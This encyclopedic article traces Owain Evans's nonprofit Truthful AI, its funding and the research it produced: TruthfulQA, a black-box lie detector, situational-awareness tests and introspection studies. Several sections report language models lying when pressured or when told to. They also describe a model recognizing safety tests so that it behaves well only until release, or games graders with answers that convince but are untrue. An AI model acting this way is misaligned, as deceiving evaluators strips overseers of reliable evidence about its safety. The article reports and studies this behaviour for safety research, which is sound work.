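# Truthful AI: how Owain Evans's Berkeley research nonprofit was founded and how its focus changed

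## Evans at Oxford and the research on AI that does not lie, up to 2022

Truthful AI is a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. Its director, Owain Evans, works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals and behavior match what their developers and users intend. The group studies language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, particularly how they generalize from their training, what information they have about themselves, and how they come to misbehave. It shares its name with a paper on AI that does not lie, which Evans and seven co-authors published in October 2021, before the group existed, while he was at the University of Oxford.

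Evans came to the subject from the study of human preferences. According to his home page, he earned his PhD at MIT with a 2015 dissertation on inferring preferences by statistical modeling. In papers from those years, he and his colleagues Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to infer what people want from their choices, even when the people are ignorant or inconsistent. This work relates fairly directly to alignment, because a machine that serves people has to learn what they want, and their behavior is a noisy guide to it.

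At Oxford, Evans did alignment research at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a university research center that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. FHI studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk that new technology could destroy or permanently cripple civilization. It was one of the first academic institutions to treat advanced AI as a serious risk, and it closed in 2024. Evans's papers from this period include a survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people and a study of human overseers who step in while a system learns by trial and error. He also worked at Ought, a nonprofit that explored how to break hard questions into small steps that people could check one at a time, and he was still on its board in September 2025.

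### Lies, truthfulness and honesty

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers train it on large amounts of human writing, mostly from the web, and it can then continue almost any passage, which is enough to answer questions and hold a conversation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the best-known example when Evans turned to the subject. Developers often add a second stage, fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on a smaller dataset chosen to bring out some behavior. The first stage rewards accurate prediction of the text, whether or not the text is true, so a model can score well by repeating a superstition that appears in the training text far more often than its refutation.

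In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) worried less about such errors than about later systems that would choose their words to achieve a goal. A company might train a sales system to say whatever is most likely to close a sale. If truth plays no part in that choice, some of what the system says will be false, and it could tell millions of people different falsehoods, each tailored to the listener.

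They called these statements lies, and defined an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure toward making it true. In ordinary usage, a liar intends to deceive and does not believe what he says. Their definition required neither, because it was unclear whether a system like GPT-3 had beliefs or intentions at all, and because the harm to the listener is the same either way. GPT-3's frequent errors mostly fell outside the definition, since they were babble that served no aim.

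The same doubt about beliefs shaped their choice between truthfulness and honesty as a target. A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. *Truthful and honest AI*, a request for research that Evans drafted at about this time, gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. If a pupil asks what shape the Earth is and the system answers "flat", it is honest but not truthful, because it reports a false belief. If it answers "round" only because that answer does better on science quizzes, it is truthful but dishonest. An honest system is sure to be truthful only if all its beliefs are true.

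Evans and colleagues recommended aiming first for truthfulness. An outsider can check whether a statement is true, but checking whether a system believes it requires a way to identify beliefs in a neural network, and a developer who wanted to cheat could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. If the rule required only honesty, a system could also comply while stating an advantageous falsehood by coming to believe it, and its developer could bring this about deliberately.

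Because perfect truthfulness is out of reach, the authors proposed a narrower rule that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the day could have recognized this. On disputed questions, the rule would mostly penalize overconfidence. For example, flatly asserting that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment might count as negligent, but the same claim would pass if the system noted that many people read the evidence differently. The rule does not catch a system that misleads with carefully chosen truths. The authors relied on follow-up questions to address this, such as whether a well-informed third party would judge the conversation misleading. A truthful system would have to answer such questions truthfully or conspicuously decline to answer.

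This standard is stricter than the one the law applies to people, who are usually liable only if they intend to deceive or cause harm. The authors had two reasons for the difference. The first is that the usual restraints on lying work less well on AI, because a program has no reputation to lose, its intent is hard to establish, and someone who automates lying at scale no longer needs human accomplices who might talk. The second is that a strict standard is less burdensome to apply to AI than to people. Developers may eventually be able to build systems that cannot lie even when their owner tells them to, and examiners can test a program before its release or record everything it says, which would be intolerable surveillance of a person. They also thought that restricting a program's speech was a smaller loss than restricting a person's.

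The paper proposed two kinds of institution to judge whether AI systems were truthful. Certifiers would examine a system and vouch for it before deployment, while adjudicators would handle complaints about particular statements afterwards. Either could be a government agency, an industry body, a department of a platform company or a decentralized project like Wikipedia. The paper called for small experiments before anyone settled on a design.

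### The objection to certifying bodies

The institutions drew the sharpest criticism in forum discussion of the paper. One commenter argued that, left alone, AI systems would say so much nonsense to get clicks that people would learn not to trust them. The commenter said prestigious certifying bodies would undermine this protection because in practice they would certify whatever fitted the party line. AI systems would then learn either to deceive or to believe false things, and the public would trust them more because they were certified.

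In the paper, Evans and colleagues had anticipated part of this and brought up the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. As preliminary safeguards, they suggested letting AI systems voice almost any opinion if they attach a caveat, basing rulings on evidence instead of precedent, and spreading the work over several bodies or a decentralized one. The commenter was unimpressed by the worry that somebody might capture one of several bodies. The commenter argued that almost all such bodies are captured already, and that the reason to have many is that one might escape capture. Another commenter doubted that the caveats would work, because partisans disagree about which claims are controversial.

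In *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), an online question session in late October, the authors answered the commenter's question about the danger. Evans doubted that distrust would protect anyone. He expected developers to make AI systems fairly reliable on uncontroversial matters, because systems that constantly produce blatant falsehoods are not much use, and he pointed out that human charlatans keep devoted followers who are not all fools. He also thought some regulation was likely whatever the paper said. A co-author agreed that the danger was real but was sceptical of leaving a problem unfixed for fear that fixing it would make people complacent. This co-author added that the paper was intended for the researchers whom politicians and executives would later consult. The commenter came to endorse the project but still asked why the regulation that would arise by default should be much worse.

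These replies deal with misplaced trust better than with capture. The authors had only a tentative list of safeguards against capture, and no working institution in which to test them.

### TruthfulQA

A certifier would also need a way to measure truthfulness, and Evans had just helped to produce one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a test of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. Stephanie Lin worked with Evans at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton was at OpenAI.

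The researchers wrote questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. They tested these on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw away the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. With that experience, they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model first. Human judges then marked the models' answers, counting an answer as truthful if it did not assert anything false. "No comment" therefore counted as truthful, so the judges separately marked whether each answer was informative.

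The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human score was 94%, based on one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. This is a rough benchmark, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter much. The gap was even wider when answers had to be informative as well as true, with the model scoring 21% and the person 87%.

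The more surprising result was that bigger models generally did worse, although they did better on most language tasks. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attributed this pattern to "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the training text. A larger model has learned that text more thoroughly, including its misconceptions.

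The authors had used the largest GPT-3 to select more than half of the questions, so the result may simply reflect that model's particular weaknesses. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that had no part in the selection, showed the same trend. Its largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The authors also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, and the bigger models did better on these control questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These results seem to be good evidence that odd phrasing was not to blame, although the authors conceded that weaknesses related to meaning are harder to rule out.

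They concluded that fine-tuning models for truthfulness was more promising than making them bigger. Later results only partly supported this. In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now tended to score highest, and that scores seemed to rise with size even in models that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning did help, as chat models scored well above untuned models of similar general ability. They were still unsure how size affects scores on the original test, in which models write their own answers.

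They wrote the post to repair the multiple-choice version of the test. Many researchers used that version because it is easy to mark, but the researcher Alex Turner had pointed out that a model could often guess the answer without any relevant knowledge. For example, several wrong options might be paraphrases of one another, so the right one stood out. The new version offers one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in length and form where possible. The revision also fixed typing errors and dropped outdated questions, leaving 791 according to *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering the behavior of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, probably came close to human performance. Scores on the old and new versions were closely correlated, so they inferred that models had not been exploiting the flaw much. They also noted that nearly all models scored higher on the new version,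 but this is weak support, since a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with five.

The revision only partly fixed the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can often answer popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. According to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), a small model that Chandak and colleagues had fine-tuned on the answer options alone scored 83% on the revised TruthfulQA. Some of that may be ordinary knowledge, because a model can recognize a false claim about knuckles without seeing the question. Ordinary knowledge less easily explains what Namjoo and colleagues found in their own audit. They gave a simple classifier six superficial features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, and it picked the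 correct answer 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Negation was the main clue. This is partly because the right answer in a test about misconceptions is often a denial, but it still lets a model score points by style. Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned set of 476 pairs in which the same features are nearly useless. These findings don't affect the 58% and 94% figures, which come from answers written out in full.

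A high score on a truthfulness test also doesn't show that a model is honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that most leading models did well on truthfulness tests but had a substantial tendency to lie when pressured to. On the MASK test, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Truthfulness was easier to check than honesty in 2021, and it now looks easier to achieve as well.

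### The request for research

Evans had wanted work on both properties. He drafted *Truthful and honest AI*, the source of the flat-Earth example, with input from Hilton, Owen Cotton-Barratt and three others. It invited researchers to apply for funding. The document is undated, but it was probably written in late 2021, because it cites the October 2021 paper and nothing from after that year.

Here Evans put alignment first, whereas the 2021 paper had concentrated on laws and institutions. Advanced systems may act in ways too complicated for people to evaluate, and people giving feedback during training could then no longer tell good behavior from bad. If a system truthfully reported the consequences of its own actions, its trainers could judge its behavior from those reports and build them into the reward. Evans called for better definitions, as well as benchmarks and training techniques.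 He also suggested using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to find out what a model believes.

Evans took up some of the list himself. The list described fine-tuning models to state how confident they are as relatively unexplored, and in 2022 he, Lin and Hilton published a paper on teaching models to express uncertainty in words. Another item, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was to test whether honesty generalizes. An experimenter would train a model to translate German, Spanish and French into English, then train it to answer questions honestly about the German and Spanish text, and then ask it about the French.

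## The move to Berkeley and the founding of the group, 2022 to 2024

Evans moved from Oxford to Berkeley in 2022 or 2023. He had funding for a research group there from the spring of 2023 and was leading it by about September of that year. The name Truthful AI had appeared in print by October 2024. It is less clear when the group became a separate charity, or whether it did so in this period.

### From Oxford to Berkeley

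According to an early 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Owain Evans*, Evans has been based in Berkeley since 2022, which is the earliest date given for the move. The same sentence mentions the founding of the group but gives no year for it. The article cites the "About us" page of the group's website, which a Wikipedia editor consulted in February 2026. The 2022 date therefore probably comes from the group itself, but it may have been written down years after the move.

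Evans kept a tie to Oxford in 2023. The University of Toronto introduced him as a research associate at Oxford's FHI in its notice for his 15 February talk, *Truthful language models and AI alignment* (*SRI Seminar Series*, 2023). On his home page in about September 2023, Evans called himself research lead of a "new AI Safety group in Berkeley" and a research associate at Oxford, where he said he had worked full-time "in the past".

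These documents are compatible with a move in 2022. "Research associate" can be a fairly loose title that someone might keep after moving abroad, and the Toronto seminar took place over Zoom, so it doesn't show where Evans was living. But the documents firmly establish only that he had stopped working full-time at Oxford by about September 2023.

A later copy of Evans's home page lists no current Oxford title. It instead lists an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, where he had been a visiting scholar in 2019. This copy is headed July 2023, but that date must be a mistake, because the page includes an interview from August 2024.

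Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The freeze may explain Evans's move, since he could hardly have built a team at an institute that was not allowed to hire. The closure came too late to be the reason, because he had raised money for a group in Berkeley about a year earlier.

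But this is only an inference from the dates. Evans did not explain on his home page why he left, and neither the Wikipedia article nor the grant records connect his move with FHI's difficulties. He may have wanted to be in Berkeley, where he already knew people and where many AI safety organizations have offices.

### The grants of 2023

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and the foundation Good Ventures paid for most of them.

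In April 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $443,716 for research led by Evans to test whether machine learning models have situational awareness. A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is a model, how developers build and test such models, and which stage it is in now. This matters for safety because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. The grants covered salaries, office space and computing time.

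Three charities received the April money: AI Safety Support, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much each received or why it used three. Good Ventures' record of the same grants, *AI Safety Support*, lists a different total, $408,971, with a note that the amount was updated in September 2025.

In May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $838,620 to Effective Ventures Foundation USA for "a new AI safety research group, led by Owain Evans". The group would focus on evaluating whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. This grant is the closest thing to a founding document. The funder had described a research project in April, but in May it described an unnamed organization.

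Open Philanthropy raised the published amount of the May grant to $1,171,120 in February 2025, and Good Ventures listed it as $1,652,076, almost twice the original figure, after another update in July 2025. The original figure is therefore the best one to use for the start-up funding, which comes to about $1.28 million with the April grants included. The July figure may also be revised, possibly downward, as the April grants were.

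The July 2025 record is also the first of the three versions to include the group's name, as "TruthfulAI". The funder evidently added the name after the 2023 grant, so the record does not show that the group had that name in 2023.

These grants were for work fairly different from what Evans had presented in Toronto that February, when he spoke about measuring truthfulness, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and using models to forecast world events. Two months later he had funding to study what models know about their own situation. The change was probably less sudden than it looks, because the talk covered papers from 2021 and 2022, while the grants were for future work.

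### How a group without a charity receives money

The funder paid existing charities because the new group apparently had no legal existence of its own. Nonprofits call this arrangement fiscal sponsorship.

American foundations can give most easily to organizations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognizes as charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. To get that status, a new group has to incorporate, appoint a board and apply to the IRS, which can take many months. It can start sooner with a sponsor, a charity that already has the status. The project's leader agrees terms with the sponsor, and the donor then pays the sponsor, which sets the money aside for the project.

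In the fullest version, the sponsor also employs the staff, signs the contracts and files the tax returns, usually for a percentage of the project's income. The project's leader decides what research to do, but the sponsor's board is legally responsible for the money. A project that outgrows the arrangement sets up its own charity, obtains a tax exemption and moves its staff and remaining funds there.

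FAR.AI, another AI safety research group, moved quickly from sponsorship to independence. According to its page *We are committed to transparency*, it spent most of 2022 as a sponsored project of the Players Philanthropy Fund and incorporated as a nonprofit that October. It publishes its application for tax exemption and its annual returns, so anyone can find the month it became independent.

### Effective Ventures as sponsor

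Evans's main sponsor, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, was much bigger than his group. It came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and was formerly the American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc*, a profile for grant seekers, describes it as a fiscal sponsor that also provides operational support. It took in about $75 million in the year to June 2023, and the first published amount of the May grant was about 1% of that.

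It also had a link to Evans's old institute, FHI, through its British sister charity, Effective Ventures UK. In that charity's *Trustees' Report* (2024), the trustees listed FHI as an organization with a similar mission with which they had been affiliated, and said the charity had at times given its affiliates financial support.

The sponsor's tax returns are good evidence that it employed Evans and did not just pass money on to him. The return for the year to June 2024, collected in ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*, lists him as "Researcher, Truthful Ai", with pay of $172,222 and other compensation of $25,358. Grantable gives his hours from the same year's return as 40 a week. Charities report pay for the calendar year that ends within their financial year, so these figures should be for 2023, which fits the dates of the grants. The previous year's return does not list Evans,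 but this is weak evidence about when he started, because charities have to name only officers and their best-paid employees.

He joined this sponsor at an awkward time, because Effective Ventures had received donations from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' American and British charities announced in *EV updates* that they had agreed to settle with the FTX bankruptcy estate and had paid it $26,786,503, the same amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They assured projects that new donations would not go toward the settlement. Sponsored projects need this assurance because their money legally belongs to the sponsor, and the sponsor's creditors might have a claim on it.

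The charities also announced that their sponsored projects would become independent legal entities, probably over one to two years. In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought the projects already ran so separately that they gained little from sharing a legal entity, while the cautious ones had to either bear the legal risks of the bolder ones or hold them back. The commenter added that a board of part-time volunteers could not sensibly oversee so many projects, each with its own chief executive.

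Another commenter asked what would happen to sponsored groups that did not appear on the Effective Ventures website, "like GovAI and Owain's team". So by December 2023 at least one outsider knew of a team under this sponsor, and knew it by its leader's name.

In April 2025, calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) wrote in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that Effective Ventures was itself winding down, and they gave 1 July 2025 as the target date for two of its projects to leave. Evans's group would also have had to leave or find another sponsor, but neither the December 2023 announcement nor the grant records gives a date for this. In July 2025, Good Ventures still listed Effective Ventures Foundation USA as the recipient of the May 2023 grant. The group may still have been under its sponsor then, or Good Ventures may have left the original wording in place.

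### The name and the legal form

The group seems to have had no public name for about its first year. In an undated list of mentors, MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, wrote only that Evans "leads a research group in Berkeley". The list must be from January 2024 or later, since it mentions a paper published that month. Evans's home page still described a "new AI Safety group" in August 2024 or later.

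The group was using the name Truthful AI by October 2024. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models can know things about themselves by introspection, listed James Chua's affiliation as Truthful AI and Evans's as both Truthful AI and UC Berkeley.

The group had taken the name Truthful AI by October 2024, and may have done so some months earlier. The home page is not strong evidence against an earlier date, because its heading was about a year out of date. The sponsor's tax return for the year ending in June 2024 includes the name "Truthful Ai", but this doesn't show that the group was using it by June. Charities file these returns months after the year ends, so the name may have been added well after October.

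None of the grant records, tax returns or announcements gives a date for Truthful AI's incorporation, a tax exemption of its own, or its departure from Effective Ventures. By September 2025 Evans was describing it as a research nonprofit that he ran, and MATS's undated profile *Owain Evans* says he runs "an independent AI Safety non-profit". Both descriptions suggest a separate charity, but people also use "nonprofit" for a project within another charity.

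The usual founding date of about 2024 is based on the group's name, not on a founding document. May 2023 is probably a better date for the start of the group's work, because by then it had a leader, a stated purpose and money to hire people. A certificate of incorporation, if one turned up, would show when the charity was legally formed, but not when the research began.

### The first staff and the mentees

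Evans is the only member of the group named in the grant records. The first two colleagues who can be identified, James Chua and Jan Betley, are both on his list of 2024 mentees, which gives Truthful AI as the place they went on to work. Chua was using Truthful AI as his affiliation by October 2024. Betley had been a software developer for more than a decade before he turned to AI safety in 2023. He then went through ARENA, a course in technical skills for alignment research, and the Astra Fellowship, which places people with experienced researchers in Berkeley.

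Constellation, a Berkeley center where several AI safety organizations share offices, runs the fellowship. The group's office is also there, according to MATS. The April 2023 grants included money for office space, but the funder did not specify where, so it is unclear whether the group was at Constellation from the beginning.

Most of the people who did the early research were scholars in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to the field with a mentor, rather than staff. Evans told prospective applicants that MATS provided full funding and office space in Berkeley. Scholars who joined him could expect one or two hours of individual meetings a week. The arrangement suited a small group because the program paid for researchers whom the group would otherwise have had to employ.

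Evans had mentored people since 2016, mainly at FHI, but he did much more mentoring once he had the new group. The 2024 copy of his home page lists 26 mentees. Ten were from 2023, twice as many as in any earlier year. Some of the ten may not have come through MATS, since he also took people from other programs.

The group depended heavily on mentees, as its author lists show. Evans's six co-authors on the 2023 paper about the "reversal curse", a failure of models to apply a learned fact in the opposite direction, were all mentees from that year. The same six wrote the first paper on situational awareness with him and Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2024, Betley and two other mentees, Johannes Treutlein and Dami Choi, were the first three authors on a paper about what models can infer from scattered training data. Another mentee, Felix Binder, was first author on *Looking Inward*.

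Few of the ten from 2023 stayed. By the time of the 2024 home page, two were at Anthropic, two were at Apollo Research, a new organization that tests models for deception, and another had gone to the British government's AI taskforce. In its first year, the group was therefore more like Evans and a changing set of visitors than a laboratory with permanent employees. Chua and Betley seem to be the start of a more permanent staff.

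### The mission as stated in 2023 and 2024

The funder described the group's purpose as evaluating whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. Evans gave a broader description on his home page. In about September 2023, and again in 2024, he listed his current focus as evaluating situational awareness and deception in language models, together with truthfulness and honesty in AI systems.

MATS explained the reasoning behind such work in its 2024 list of mentors. Many scenarios for AI accidents or misuse involve capabilities, such as sophisticated deception, that nobody had yet demonstrated in a real system. If researchers could test existing models for these capabilities, policymakers and other researchers would have firmer evidence to work from. MATS listed Evans under this heading alongside Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, each with a separate research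 agenda.

Evans and colleagues offered scholars projects that aimed to define and measure situational awareness, and to predict when other dangerous capabilities, such as deception or misaligned goals, would emerge. The projects would also study out-of-context reasoning, in which a model answers a prompt using facts from its training that the prompt does not contain, without writing out any steps. This is relevant to the first two aims because a model could learn from its training text how developers test models, and then use that knowledge during a test even if the prompt does not mention it.

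The two remaining projects were closer to Evans's work at Oxford. One was to detect deception and dishonesty with "black-box" methods, which use only a model's answers and not its inner workings. The other was to use language models to improve people's knowledge and judgment. The examples given were TruthfulQA and Autocast, a test of how well models forecast world events. Truthfulness in the sense of the 2021 paper was now last on the list, although the group had already taken its name from that paper or was about to.

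## From lying to self-knowledge: the research of 2023 and 2024

Evans's research shifted from lying to self-knowledge over 2023 and 2024, with some overlap between the two. In September 2023, he and that year's mentees published a method for catching lies, a first paper on situational awareness, and a study of a gap in what models learn from their training. Most of the models in this work were versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama. All of them are now several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

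### Catching a lie from unrelated answers

In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues built a lie detector that works without access to a model's inner workings or the true answer to the question. They counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model gave the right answer when asked in the ordinary way. The 2021 paper had defined AI lies without requiring the system to believe or know anything, but the 2023 definition included a workable test of what the model knows.

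The researchers expected a model that had just lied to answer later questions differently. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions and used the same ones whatever the suspected lie was about. Some were about lying, some were factual (is Venezuela in Asia?), and some were nonsense in an invented language. After a suspicious answer, the researchers asked one of the questions, noted the reply, reset the conversation and asked the next. A simple statistical classifier then used the 48 replies to estimate the probability that the model had lied. They trained it only on GPT-3.5, using answers the model gave when told to lie or to be honest.

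The researchers scored the detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored above 0.99 on new topics and also worked on nearly all the models they had fine-tuned to lie. It did much worse when nobody had asked the model to lie, scoring 0.76 when GPT-3.5 played roles such as a salesperson with a reason to mislead a customer. When a model went along with a user's mistaken suggestion, the detector scored 0.42, worse than guessing, although a version that used the model's yes and no probabilities reached 0.74. These cases are closer to the lies people worry about, so they are probably the better test of the method.

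The lie detector's output closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It could therefore flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and miss one that had lied but was then told to be truthful. The simplest method, asking "Did you just lie?", failed because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying.

### "Taken out of context"

While the detector reads a model's state from outside, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) concerns what a model could know about its own state. The paper defines a model as situationally aware if the model knows in technical detail how developers build and test such models, can recognize which stage it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself.

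To explain the last part, they imagined Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He would learn facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentioned that the actor needs a daily medicine, he wouldn't go looking for it. Similarly, a model might learn everything written about safety tests but not use it, because it does not connect the information with its own situation.

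A model that did make the connection could recognize a safety test the first time it encountered one. It might then behave well only until its release, or exploit a flaw in the test, for instance by giving answers that the graders find convincing instead of true ones. Either way, the model would appear safe and nobody would have a reason to doubt the result. The worst cases also require a model with bad goals and the ability to plan, and the researchers tested for neither.

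The researchers thought that models like GPT-3 had very little situational awareness to measure directly. They instead measured out-of-context reasoning, the use of facts from training that are not in the prompt, which they regarded as a building block of situational awareness.

For the experiment they invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their answers. Then they asked the model an ordinary question in English and had it answer as Pangolin. The prompt didn't mention German, so the model had to use the description from its fine-tuning.

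At first this failed. After fine-tuning on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples from other chatbots did not help without the paraphrases. The researchers did not settle why rewording matters so much.

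An accuracy of 17% is still low, but scores rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and Llama families, which was more worrying. Models did worse when the prompt identified a chatbot only indirectly, for instance by the company that made it, which required them to combine facts from two documents. The best score on that version was 9%.

The last experiment came closest to the feared scenario. The researchers trained a small Llama model by trial and error, giving it up to one point for a positive film review and ten points for replying in German. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon learned to reply in German, and did so 88% of the time. A control model trained without those descriptions never learned to do this. The experiment was a toy example, and the researchers cautioned that even near-perfect scores on their main tests would not show a dangerous level of situational awareness.

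### What a model picks up from its training

While doing this work, the researchers noticed that a model trained on a sentence linking two things often could not recall the link in the other direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. When the training sentences gave the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but it never could when the sentences gave the name first.

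Models could make the reversal when the sentence was in the prompt, so the problem lay in how they store what they learn. The problem also depended on the kind of training. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model trained to fill gaps in text scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that models did far better on reversal tasks when trained on text both forwards and backwards.

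*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that models can draw many more conclusions from their training data than the Reversal Curse had suggested. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities identified only by a number, such as "City 50337". No single distance was enough to identify a city, and the researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometers of it. They then asked the model to name each numbered city, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, and it was right 56% of the time on average.

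Deleting dangerous facts from a model's training text may not be enough to make it safer, because the model might reconstruct a fact from the hints that remain. Models did this unreliably on harder problems, and the authors thought models of the time were unlikely to manage it where safety was at stake. The results still surprised people. Evans had informally asked several alignment researchers beforehand whether such experiments would work, and most said no.

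### Evans's reasons and the Situational Awareness Dataset

Evans told this story in an August 2024 interview with Michaël Trazzi, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, and gave his reasons for the newer work. He still listed deception as a dangerous capability, along with situational awareness and hidden reasoning. Situational awareness mattered because he thought most of the risk comes from systems that make long-term plans, and a system that doesn't understand what it is will plan badly.

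He also gave a more personal reason, which was that he looks for subjects that need some philosophical work, where people discuss an idea but haven't fully defined it or found a way to measure it. Situational awareness fitted that description well in 2023, much as truthfulness had in 2021. He added that AI companies and government safety institutes were interested in measuring situational awareness, while academics tended to be more sceptical of applying such concepts to language models.

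In 2024, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published a measure of situational awareness called the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). According to Evans, it has seven task categories and more than 12,000 questions. Some questions cover facts about the model, such as when its developer released it. Others test whether the model can tell its own writing from a person's, or whether a prompt comes from training or from a test. One task gives different instructions to humans and to AI systems, so the model has to act on the knowledge that it is an AI. Many models had surprising difficulty with this task.

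At the time of the interview, the best model, Claude 3.5, scored 54, and Evans estimated that a realistic maximum was around 90. The best score had been rising by about 10 points a year, which suggested that models would reach that maximum in roughly three years. He did not claim that any particular score would make a model dangerous.

Evans was also cautious about the most striking results. When the researchers asked models to describe themselves and their situation, in a prompt that didn't mention AI, Claude 3 Opus guessed that it might be part of a study of self-awareness. A version of GPT-4 with no training as an assistant brought up AI in 15 of 20 answers. Evans thought this version probably had no real knowledge of its situation and had only learned that such questions are typical of conversations with an AI.

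Researchers are still building tests of this kind. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for instance, includes 453 expert-level questions, and a model must judge whether it knows the answer to each one.

### "Looking Inward"

A model can pass much of SAD by learning facts about itself from its developer. In October 2024, Binder and colleagues looked for self-knowledge that a model could not have learned that way. They defined introspection as the ability to report a fact about oneself that a stronger model would not report even with the same training data. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" doesn't qualify, because GPT-4o probably learned that from its training data.

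The researchers first recorded a model's answers to ordinary questions, such as how to continue a list of animals. They then asked it about the same questions as hypotheticals, such as what the second character of its answer would be if it had to continue the list. Asking only for a property of the answer stopped the model from ignoring the hypothetical and simply continuing the list. Models did poorly at first, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama 70B on correct predictions of its own behavior. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior, and compared the two on sets of questions that neither had trained on.

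Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, given examples of Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the stronger model, so it should have done at least as well if the examples were all that mattered. Giving it more examples hardly helped after the first 10,000. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's.

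In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on another model's direct answers to change its behavior, with no hypothetical questions in the data. Its predictions about itself partly shifted to match, agreeing with its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. Binder and colleagues suggested that a model might work out its answer without writing it down, then identify the relevant property of that answer.

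If so, it should struggle when the answer is long, and it did. Models could not usefully predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user who questioned its answer (74.5% against 76.5%). The training did not consistently improve scores on SAD, except on one task that closely resembled the training. The authors admitted that the ability had no practical use yet, since anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it. They hoped that a stronger version would let models report their own beliefs and goals, which was close to what Evans had wanted from honest AI in 2021.

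### The dispute over introspection

The most direct challenge came from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025). It pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and that one model may predict itself better because of those differences rather than through any special access to itself. Showing the advantage in both models doesn't remove this objection, since each model's own habits might be easier for it to learn.

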